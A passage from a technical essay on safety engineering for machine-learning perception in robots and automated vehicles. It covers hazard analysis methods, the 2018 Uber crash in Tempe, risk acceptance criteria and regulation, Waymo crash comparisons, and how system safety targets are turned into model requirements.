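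| Attribute | Fixed or variable | What the domain includes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and doors | Fixed | Plaster, wood and clear glass | The obstacle detector |
| Light | Variable | Darkness to direct sun | The obstacle detector |
| Furniture | Variable | Chairs on castors, boxes, clear containers | The obstacle detector |
| Floor | Variable | Dry or recently mopped | The brakes, and the detector if the floor reflects |
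| People | Variable | Staff, visitors and occasional children | The detector, and how bad a collision would be |

The last column helps separate the robot's domain from the detector's. Osborne and Hawkins use moisture as an example, since water can make the floor slippery or obscure a sensor. Loss of grip changes the robot's stopping distance but not the images the model receives, so it belongs only in the robot's domain. Aviation developers have to define a separate domain for the ML component, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

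A vague description hides hazards. York's manual warns against an entry that just reads "doors", because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a transparent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, an entry for "people" doesn't distinguish children from adults.

Too much detail, on the other hand, creates unnecessary analysis. Ten attributes with five values each give nearly ten million (5¹⁰) combinations, most of which will make no difference to safety. Osborne and Hawkins add that cataloguing every object's size, colour and texture can lead developers to build abilities the robot doesn't need. They recommend starting with a few broad entries and adding detail only when the hazard analysis shows it is needed.

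For example, Osborne and Hawkins's hazard analysis identified three objects that the robot's sensors might have trouble detecting: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. Further analysis showed that at 11 lux or less, with the lamps out, the robot would be effectively blind if its infrared camera also failed. "Light" therefore needed a dividing line at 11 lux, which nobody could have known at the start. Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have tried the approach on only one system.

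A customer's site may also differ from the one the designers had in mind. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore proposes a second document, the target operating domain, which describes the actual deployment and its specific location. Comparing the two documents would show, for example, that one customer's building has a glass-walled atrium that the designers did not plan for.

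The domain is still too large to analyse as a whole, so the team divides it into scenarios. In one scenario from York's manual, the robot and an office worker approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. The analyst sets a start and an end, lists the steps between them, and marks each point where the robot needs a yes-or-no answer ("is an obstacle present in the planned path?") or must choose what to do. For example, at an obstacle the robot can carry on, slow down, change path or stop.

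### HAZOP: how an output can be wrong

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came from the chemical industry. As *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains, the method assumes that accidents arise from deviations from what the designers intended. A team with varied expertise searches for these deviations by applying a list of guide words to each part of the design.

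Suppose the robot's obstacle detector is meant to report every object in the planned path ten times a second, with its distance and type. Four guide words give these results (the figures are invented):

- **No.** The detector reports nothing when a clear container stands in the path, and the robot drives into it.
- **More.** The detector reports more distance than there really is, so the robot brakes too late. It might also report more objects than there are and stop for a reflection, and somebody walking behind could trip over it.
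- **Late.** The report is correct but arrives half a second late. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot is by then 0.75 metres closer to the object.
- **Other than.** The detector reports a standing person as a coat stand. The robot plans to pass close by, and the person steps back into its path.

Recall covers only the missed container. The other faults need requirements of their own on distance error, false alarms, delay and classification.

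Analysts have adapted the guide words for ML. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies them to the system, the development of the model and the model's internal layers. It adds "perturbed" to cover outside attackers. The method helps analysts find causes, such as a poor choice of the settings that developers fix before training. But even a deep analysis of the detector reveals little about what the robot does with a correct report.

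### STPA: when a command is unsafe

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a hazard analysis method derived from STAMP, a framework based on systems theory. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers in a system, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then look for contexts in which a controller would create a hazard by failing to give a command, giving it when it would cause harm, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ending it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for causes, such as wrong feedback from a model.

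The robot's planning software gives the command to stop. It would be unsafe for the planner not to stop the robot when a person is in its path and within braking distance, or to stop it in front of a fire exit during an evacuation. The planner might also end a stop too soon. Suppose a woman standing in front of the robot crouches to pick up some papers and drops below the sensors' field of view. The detector correctly reports that nothing is in view, and the robot moves off.

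In that last case the detector meets its specification, so a HAZOP of its output would probably miss the hazard. York's manual gives a similar medical example, in which an insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but does not change the infusion rate.

STPA is weaker on the details of an error. An analyst can write "wrong feedback from the detector" as a cause without asking whether the fault is a missing object, a wrong distance or a delay. HAZOP's guide words make the analyst ask this. For the office robot, Osborne and Hawkins used HAZOP after a different method, York's own analysis of the safety of a machine's decisions. The HAZOP added requirements to detect moving objects within a set distance and to detect particular objects that are difficult for the sensors.

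### FRAM: when normal variations combine

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for accidents in which everything stays within its normal range. They describe how each task varies in everyday work and how the variations affect one another. Neither of the previous two methods is designed mainly to find such accidents.

Suppose the robot detects people at a blind corner from 1.6 metres away (the figures are again invented). It travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and another 0.6 metres while stopping, which leaves a gap of 0.55 metres. In dim evening light the detector takes slightly longer, so the robot travels an extra 0.3 metres before braking. A freshly mopped floor lengthens the stop by 0.3 metres. Either change alone leaves a gap of 0.25 metres, but with both, the robot stops 5 centimetres too far forward. An analyst who checked the light and the floor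 separately would have judged both acceptable.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest combining STPA with FRAM for self-driving vehicles, starting with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and remote computers. Their suggestion is not based on a trial comparing the methods. FRAM takes time because analysts have to find out how cleaners, drivers and maintenance staff really work. It is more likely to be worth the effort for a robot in a busy building than for the slicer's camera, which has few other activities around it.

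### The same error with different consequences

The severity of a model's error depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. York's manual describes a robot that fails to detect an obstacle and keeps going. Hitting an adult may cause a bruise or a cut, but hitting a small child may break bones. At a roundabout, a car that fails to detect another car may cause minor injuries, but failing to detect a cyclist in the same position may be fatal.

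York's manual records each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings, and its decision. With a column for harm, three entries for the office robot might read:

| What the robot is doing | State of the surroundings | Decision | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following its planned path | Cardboard box in the path | Keeps its speed and direction | Damaged box |
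| Following its planned path | Adult standing in the path | Keeps its speed and direction | Bruise or cut |
| Following its planned path | Small child standing in the path | Keeps its speed and direction | Broken bones |

These entries omit how the robot perceived the obstacle, because York treats that as a possible cause. The child may have been hurt because the robot failed to detect her, or because it detected her and responded wrongly. A team should still list these causes separately, since a better detector would prevent only the first.

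*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how experts in the car industry combine an operating scenario with a malfunction, then rate each combination by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and how well the people involved could control it.

*The missing link* (2021) applies this to individual camera frames. In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector misses an approaching car for one frame, nothing may happen, but a longer run of missed frames could make the waiting car pull out in front of a driver who may be unable to stop. The paper counts a sequence of errors as a hazardous misperception only if it causes dangerous behaviour in a particular scenario. This definition is more useful for writing requirements than an average error rate, which hides runs of errors, as it did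 with the stop signs.

### What a reviewer can ask for

No team can prove that its list of hazards is complete. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) states that designers cannot capture all the relevant scenarios of the open world in advance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a team can justify the general categories of accident on its list fairly easily, while hazards that arise from a machine's functions depend on the system and sometimes on the mission.

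*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) looks back at an analysis by Stolte and colleagues, whose experts worked directly from the operating domain and the possible malfunctions. The results contained 14 distinct operating scenarios, but a reviewer could not tell from that number whether any were missing.

A reviewer can, however, ask how the team searched for hazards. Every attribute of the domain and every decision point should lead either to an entry on the hazard list or to a written reason for leaving it out. York's manual suggests an independent review by a qualified person and simulations that explore other situations and decisions. It also recommends checking the operating scenarios against records from machines in service. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that reviews should continue at fixed points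 after deployment. None of these checks sets a threshold for a sufficient search, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* criticises SACE for giving little guidance on how to achieve coverage of scenarios in simulation.

The team can use field records to estimate an upper limit on how often unlisted scenarios will occur. If 1,000 logged trips contain none, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 trips in 1,000 will contain one, provided that later trips resemble those in the log. At 100 trips a day, that limit still allows an unlisted scenario roughly every three days, and it does not measure how dangerous the scenario would be.

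### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's design as well as the events of that night.

The operating domain for Uber's self-driving test car covered roads, speed and weather, but not where people might cross. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. Uber limited it to 45 miles per hour, kept it off highways, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. It could drive by day or night.

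The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict the object's path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no such default prediction for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might predict a crossing from their movement if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* concludes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

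NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
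| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

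The sensors found the woman early enough. At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres,

or about 42 metres allowing for the limit on how quickly braking could build up. But the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane, so it had no reason to brake.

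The crash shows the need for a requirement that, for any object moving towards the car's path, whatever its class and wherever it crosses, the system must predict the object's path from its observed movement and begin braking in time to stop. More accurate classification alone would not have met this requirement, because even with a steady "pedestrian" label the system might not have predicted a crossing. The guide word "other than" would have led analysts to consider wrong labels. Using STPA, they would have asked when failing to brake is unsafe, and a person crossing between junctions is an obvious answer.

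Uber had recognised this hazard. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained them for this and relied on them to control the hazard. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking at her phone. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

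Uber later changed the software to allow for jaywalking, to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to stop holding back emergency braking. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but the developers already knew what the replay contained. A reviewer would also want results for people crossing at other points on the route with pushchairs, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys.

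## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Uber knew that people crossed its test route away from crosswalks, and it relied on an operator to brake for them. To judge whether that was good enough, a reviewer would need a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers and regulators mostly use one of the following five, or a combination:

| Criterion | Rule | Data it needs |
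|---|---|---|
| ALARP with tolerability limits | Keep each person's risk below a fixed limit, then reduce it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | Each person's yearly risk; the cost and effect of each further measure |
| At least as safe as the existing system | A new system must carry no more risk overall than the one it replaces | The accident record of a comparable system |
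| Absolute failure rate | Dangerous failures must be rarer than a set figure | Failure rates for the parts, or a very long record of use |
| Comparison with a competent human | The system must be at least as safe as a careful, competent person doing the same task | A description or record of how such people perform |
| Net benefit | The whole population must suffer less harm with the system than without it | Accident rates with and without it, and a forecast of how much people will use it |

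### ALARP and the tolerability limits

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts and workplace safety law had long used the idea of reasonable practicability, but the numerical limits came from the debate about nuclear power. HSE published its first document on tolerable risk in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies the approach to hazards in general.

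HSE sorts risks into three regions. It treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever their benefits, except in unusual cases. It regards risks below a lower limit as broadly acceptable and would not usually ask for them to be reduced further. People tolerate a risk between the two limits for its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

The framework combines simpler rules to offset their weaknesses. If the only rule is that everyone has a right not to face more than a set level of risk, analysts tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A rule that only compares costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may bear. HSE also considers requiring everyone to use the best available technology, but objects that furniture makers would then have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

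HSE puts the upper limit for an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. The broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because the risks in most British industries are much lower. In 1999/2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

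A low figure doesn't always mean a risk is acceptable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which was below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

ALARP's main advantage is that it combines a limit on each person's risk with continuing pressure to reduce it. Its main difficulty is deciding when further safety measures are no longer required. As an invented example, suppose a second camera on a driverless shuttle costs £30,000 over the vehicle's life and would prevent 0.005 deaths. If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £10,000, so the cost is three times the benefit. HSE has not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so two competent analysts could disagree about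 whether to fit the camera.

For ordinary equipment, established good practice usually answers that question, and HSE says its criteria rely heavily on it. Developers of ML components have much less established practice to follow. They can nearly always collect another 10,000 training images, but there is no agreed way to decide when more images would no longer be worth the cost.

### From a yearly limit to an hourly rate

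Engineers need a rate per hour to compare with failure rates. Take a woman who spends two hours a day, 250 days a year, in streets that she shares with driverless shuttles. Over her 500 hours of exposure, HSE's two figures for the public become

10⁻⁴ ÷ 500 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the upper limit, and

10⁻⁶ ÷ 500 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at the broadly acceptable level.

The upper limit is one death in five million hours of exposure, and the broadly acceptable level is one in 500 million. A project has to choose a target within that hundredfold range, and the choice affects the engineering. Suppose that one shuttle is always near a particular person and that one in 100 of its dangerous failures would kill her. At the upper limit, the shuttle could fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is too lax for even the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508. At the broadly acceptable level, it could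 fail dangerously only 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which requires level 2.

The calculation should use the most exposed person, since the limit applies to each individual. For a street trader who is there for 2,000 hours a year, the hourly rates would have to be four times lower. The number of people exposed also matters, although an individual limit does not depend on it. If a million residents each bore a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, about 100 would die every year, compared with about one if the risk were 1 in a million.

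HSE has a separate guideline for single accidents that kill many people. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is expected more than once every 5,000 years. The guideline does not cover a fault in a model shared by a whole fleet, which could kill people one at a time in different cities.

A project that adopts the upper limit as its target misuses it, because ALARP requires the project to reduce risk further wherever reasonably practicable. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses HSE's figures.

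### Comparison with existing systems, and absolute rates

French railway engineers call the second criterion GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one, because the railway has decades of accident records and passengers lose nothing overall. It works less well for tasks that no machine has done before, and engineers often choose ML for such tasks. The criterion can also be very easy to meet. The slicer with a hand-detecting camera would only have to injure fewer people than the same slicer without one, which might be possible even with a poor camera.

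An absolute failure rate avoids the need for a comparison each time, though somebody has to choose the figure. The airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours began as a comparison with older aircraft. Guidance from the aviation authorities starts from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with failures of aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. It then assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Each condition is therefore allowed

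10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Designers can divide such a figure among components, as with the slicer's interlock. But for a model that interprets camera images, no practical amount of testing could directly confirm a rate this low.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have been in force since 2022. As adopted, they require the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for vehicles comparable with today's cars, buses and lorries. The manufacturer can use a different measure with justification. The footnote's figure looks close to the 2 × 10⁻⁷ calculated for the woman in the street, but it covers everyone a vehicle might kill in an hour, while hers is the risk to one person.

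### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, uses two of the five criteria. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also be aimed at making British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles, which is a net-benefit test.

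The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, contains a draft of the statement. The principles were still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September (date from the law firm CMS's briefing, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

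The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, asked the public about three possible standards for automated vehicles: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The government has chosen the careful and competent driver because it considers this a higher standard than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

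The draft has no numerical target. The Department for Transport explains that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that local police data are not always reliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft therefore describes the behaviour expected of a vehicle, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers.

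That last step is an assumption, because a car could show every listed behaviour in its tests and still have a rare perception fault that no careful driver has. Examiners can infer a lot about a human learner from a short drive because people who handle one junction well usually handle similar ones well, but the same inference is weaker for a trained model.

The description of the driver is also vague. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch approval authority is considering defining the driver more precisely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would give assessors a driver to compare the car with, but not a crash rate for such drivers.

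A companion document from the Department for Transport (2026) summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents thought any human benchmark was unambitious and pointed out that the public holds railways and airlines to stricter standards. Others doubted that anyone had a practical method for comparing cars with human drivers at scale. They preferred to judge the quality of design and testing before approval and to compare crash records afterwards.

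The United Nations has chosen much the same benchmark. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for driverless vehicles in June. One is a regulation under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals, and the other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as Canada put into effect through their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

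The regulation under the 1958 treaty was not yet in force in December 2026. United Nations (2026), a formal notice dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, and will have to monitor their vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the forum's March session, the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on pass-or-fail criteria. Each manufacturer will therefore still have to work out what "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver" means for its own detector.

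### What the crash records show

Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes data on enough miles for a good comparison with human drivers. Waymo conducted what appears to be the most recent peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, but it is a preprint. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a third study, which used insurance claims.

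| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes, matched for vehicle type, road type and location | Between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (confidence interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76–98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without motorways | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |
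| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers, then drivers of the newest vehicles | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles |

Kusano and colleagues also found significantly lower rates for all crash types combined, whether they counted reported injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries.

Deciding which crashes to count was difficult because Waymo had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while over half of all American crashes never reach the police. Teoh and colleagues read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged that only 22 per cent of the incidents involving automated vehicles certainly or possibly met that test. The more strictly they applied it, the better Waymo would have looked.

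IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 remaining driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The crash rate was therefore 68 per cent lower for Waymo, with a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent from chance variation in a count of 64, assuming the crashes were independent. That range does not include errors in judging which crashes to count.

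The results also varied between cities. IIHS reports a rate 76 per cent below human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above in Austin, where the sample was small. Someone deciding whether to allow driverless cars in a new city would want to know why San Francisco differed so much from Phoenix.

Empty cars complicate comparisons of injury rates between driverless and human-driven vehicles. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the gap in severity, and although they spare people from injury,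 that part of the gap is not evidence of better driving.

None of these studies compares Waymo with careful and competent drivers, because the human crash records cover all drivers. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is better than that of careful drivers if they crash half as often as the average (2.03), but worse if they crash a quarter as often (1.02). The American evidence is therefore more relevant to the British net-benefit test than to the careful-driver test, and results may differ on British roads.

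Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison over this distance. The recent death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers covering 50 million miles would have more than an even chance of killing nobody. The figures for serious injuries also rest on small counts. Waymo's own later data show 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or 35 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 38.

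### When a better average hides new victims

In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on the roads each year, 60 in vehicles and 40 on foot. With driverless cars, 20 die in vehicles and 50 on foot. Total deaths fall by 30 per cent, so the cars pass the net-benefit test, but most of the benefit goes to people who ride in cars, and ten more pedestrians die each year.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that a better average safety record is not enough. In his view, an acceptably safe vehicle must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. A court would not accept 20 years of good driving as an excuse for running a red light, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to a similar duty of care. He also objects to using a fleet's good overall record to justify leaving a known, repeated fault uncorrected.

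Machines can also fail in ways that human drivers rarely do. Teoh and colleagues describe a driverless Cruise car that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car then dragged the pedestrian, whereas most human drivers would stop after hitting somebody. This might appear in crash statistics as a single pedestrian injury, with nothing to mark it as a new kind of failure.

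People who defend judging safety by averages reply that the public notices a machine's mistakes and overlooks the far more numerous mistakes of human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads this association of American state highway safety offices, objects that the public expects these vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths caused by human drivers. He wants regulators to judge the vehicles on data from millions of miles instead of one viral video. If the vehicles are safer, delaying their launch also harms people, though nobody can identify those whom an earlier launch would have saved.

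The available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars do not shift risk onto pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. Jang found that crashes while turning across traffic and single-vehicle crashes each make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. However, Jang's preprint relies on a language model to classify the crashes, and it compares shares of crashes without measuring how often they occur.

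These results only partly answer Koopman's objection. A category such as "pedestrian" combines adults with small children and wheelchair users, and a detector might do well on adults and badly on the other two groups. When a small group has few crashes, failing to find a significant increase is weak evidence that there was none. The results also don't apply to other companies, whose cars may make different mistakes.

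A criterion can include both concerns. Under the sixth principle in the British draft, vehicles should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The wording doesn't specify how large an increase is disproportionate, or whether wheelchair users count as a separate group. A developer could be stricter by setting a maximum risk for each group as well as for the average. It could also add requirements for particular failures. After Cruise's crash, an obvious requirement is that a car that has hit a person must stay still until it has located the person.

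### Who may choose

Engineers can estimate what each criterion would demand and cost, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable or who should bear the risk. HSE describes its limits as the result of long deliberation and negotiation, and says they reflect the values of the people with a stake in the decision. Its guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Members of Parliament discussed the risk from these plants, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

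The developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the system while others may be injured. Using a regulator's figure for acceptable risk does not remove the conflict. As Brightmine's *R2P2* points out, HSE wrote *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* to explain how it makes its own decisions, not to give companies guidance on what they have to do.

For British roads, Parliament has set the aims and ministers are choosing the standard after public consultation. The developer must then turn the standard into figures for its own vehicle and defend them to the authority that approves the vehicle. Many other systems have no criterion set by law, and developers of general-purpose AI models have largely had to write their own.

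The office robot falls between these cases because British workplace law would require its owner to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, but nobody has set a limit for delivery robots. Its developer could propose HSE's broadly acceptable level for both staff and visitors, with a separate check on the risk to children. The employer would need to consult the staff, and someone independent of the developer should be free to reject the proposal. The safety case should record who agreed to the figure and how many hours of exposure they assumed.

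## Turning a system target into requirements on the model and its data

Once a project has an agreed limit on accidents, its engineers have to turn it into requirements that an ML developer can build to and test against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, calls specification a persistent bottleneck because safety requirements for learning-enabled systems are scattered across regulations, engineering documents, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. One of the few published attempts to derive a model's requirements from a system target concerns automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

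### From the lane to the camera frame

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car travelling at a constant 31 metres per second, about 70 miles per hour, on an American highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. An ML model finds the lane markings in the camera images. A lane tracker then estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

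The top-level requirement is that the car stays within a safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one departure in 100 million hours. The team takes this figure as given and allots slightly less than half of it to perception, using published failure rates for the components of self-driving cars. Perception then has two requirements:

- The estimated position in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
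- When the markings disappear from view, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for no more than 0.94 seconds.

The team later treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers 44 metres. If the controller followed a position that was wrong by 0.66 metres, 0.29 metres would remain between the car and the line. Limiting an error's duration as well as its size makes sense here, because a car hardly moves sideways in a hundredth of a second.

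Up to this point the work is fairly conventional. For example, an analysis for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, applied HAZOP and STPA to a generic lane-centring system and produced 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements. The York team follows a single hazard but extends the analysis to the model itself.

### A template for requirements on an ML component

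Shahbeigi and colleagues first try an ordinary template, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which produces the requirement "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector SHALL output the detected lane positions." A detector that reported every marking two metres from its true place would arguably comply, because the requirement doesn't specify how accurate the positions must be, how often they may be wrong or for how long. This wording is adequate only for a component that either does its job or has a fault.

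The team therefore proposes a longer template. The right-hand column below fills it in for the lane detector, using the study's figures where it gives them (the context and the confidence level are invented):

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operating domain where the requirement applies | On a highway in sunshine |
| Condition | The circumstances that bring it into force | when lane markings are visible, |
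| Metric | The quantity to measure | the error in a marking's sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit | shall not exceed 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The number of frames that the limit covers | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | How often the model may break the limit | with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, |
| Confidence | How sure the team must be | at 95 per cent confidence. |

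Ordinary templates lack the last three fields because conventional software rarely needs them. A single wrong output from conventional code is a fault, so there is no need to count frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software. Developers of a perception model know that some errors will remain, so they have to state how many they will accept.

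The context field also matters more for a model than for ordinary code. A guard switch closes the same way in sun and rain, but a model that reads markings well in one may fail in the other.

The confidence field needs a clearer definition. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how much of the time a condition must hold, such as 90 per cent, and as uncertainty about the requirement. Under the first meaning, the limit could lapse for a tenth of the time, so a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean almost nothing. Under the second, 90 per cent would describe how well the evidence supports that probability. A project should state which meaning it uses.

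The team writes separate requirements for position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs without a usable detection. It ignores detected markings shorter than 30 centimetres, to exclude debris and scraps of worn paint, and expects to revise that length after testing. It treats a false marking close to the car as more dangerous than one beyond the true line, because the closer one can pull the car sideways.

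### Checking the derivation of the accuracy figure

The ML developer receives four requirements. Accuracy, the share of all the model's classifications that are correct, must be at least 0.889. Recall must exceed 0.910 and precision must exceed 0.995. The average squared error in the position of correctly detected markings must be below "0.66 m".

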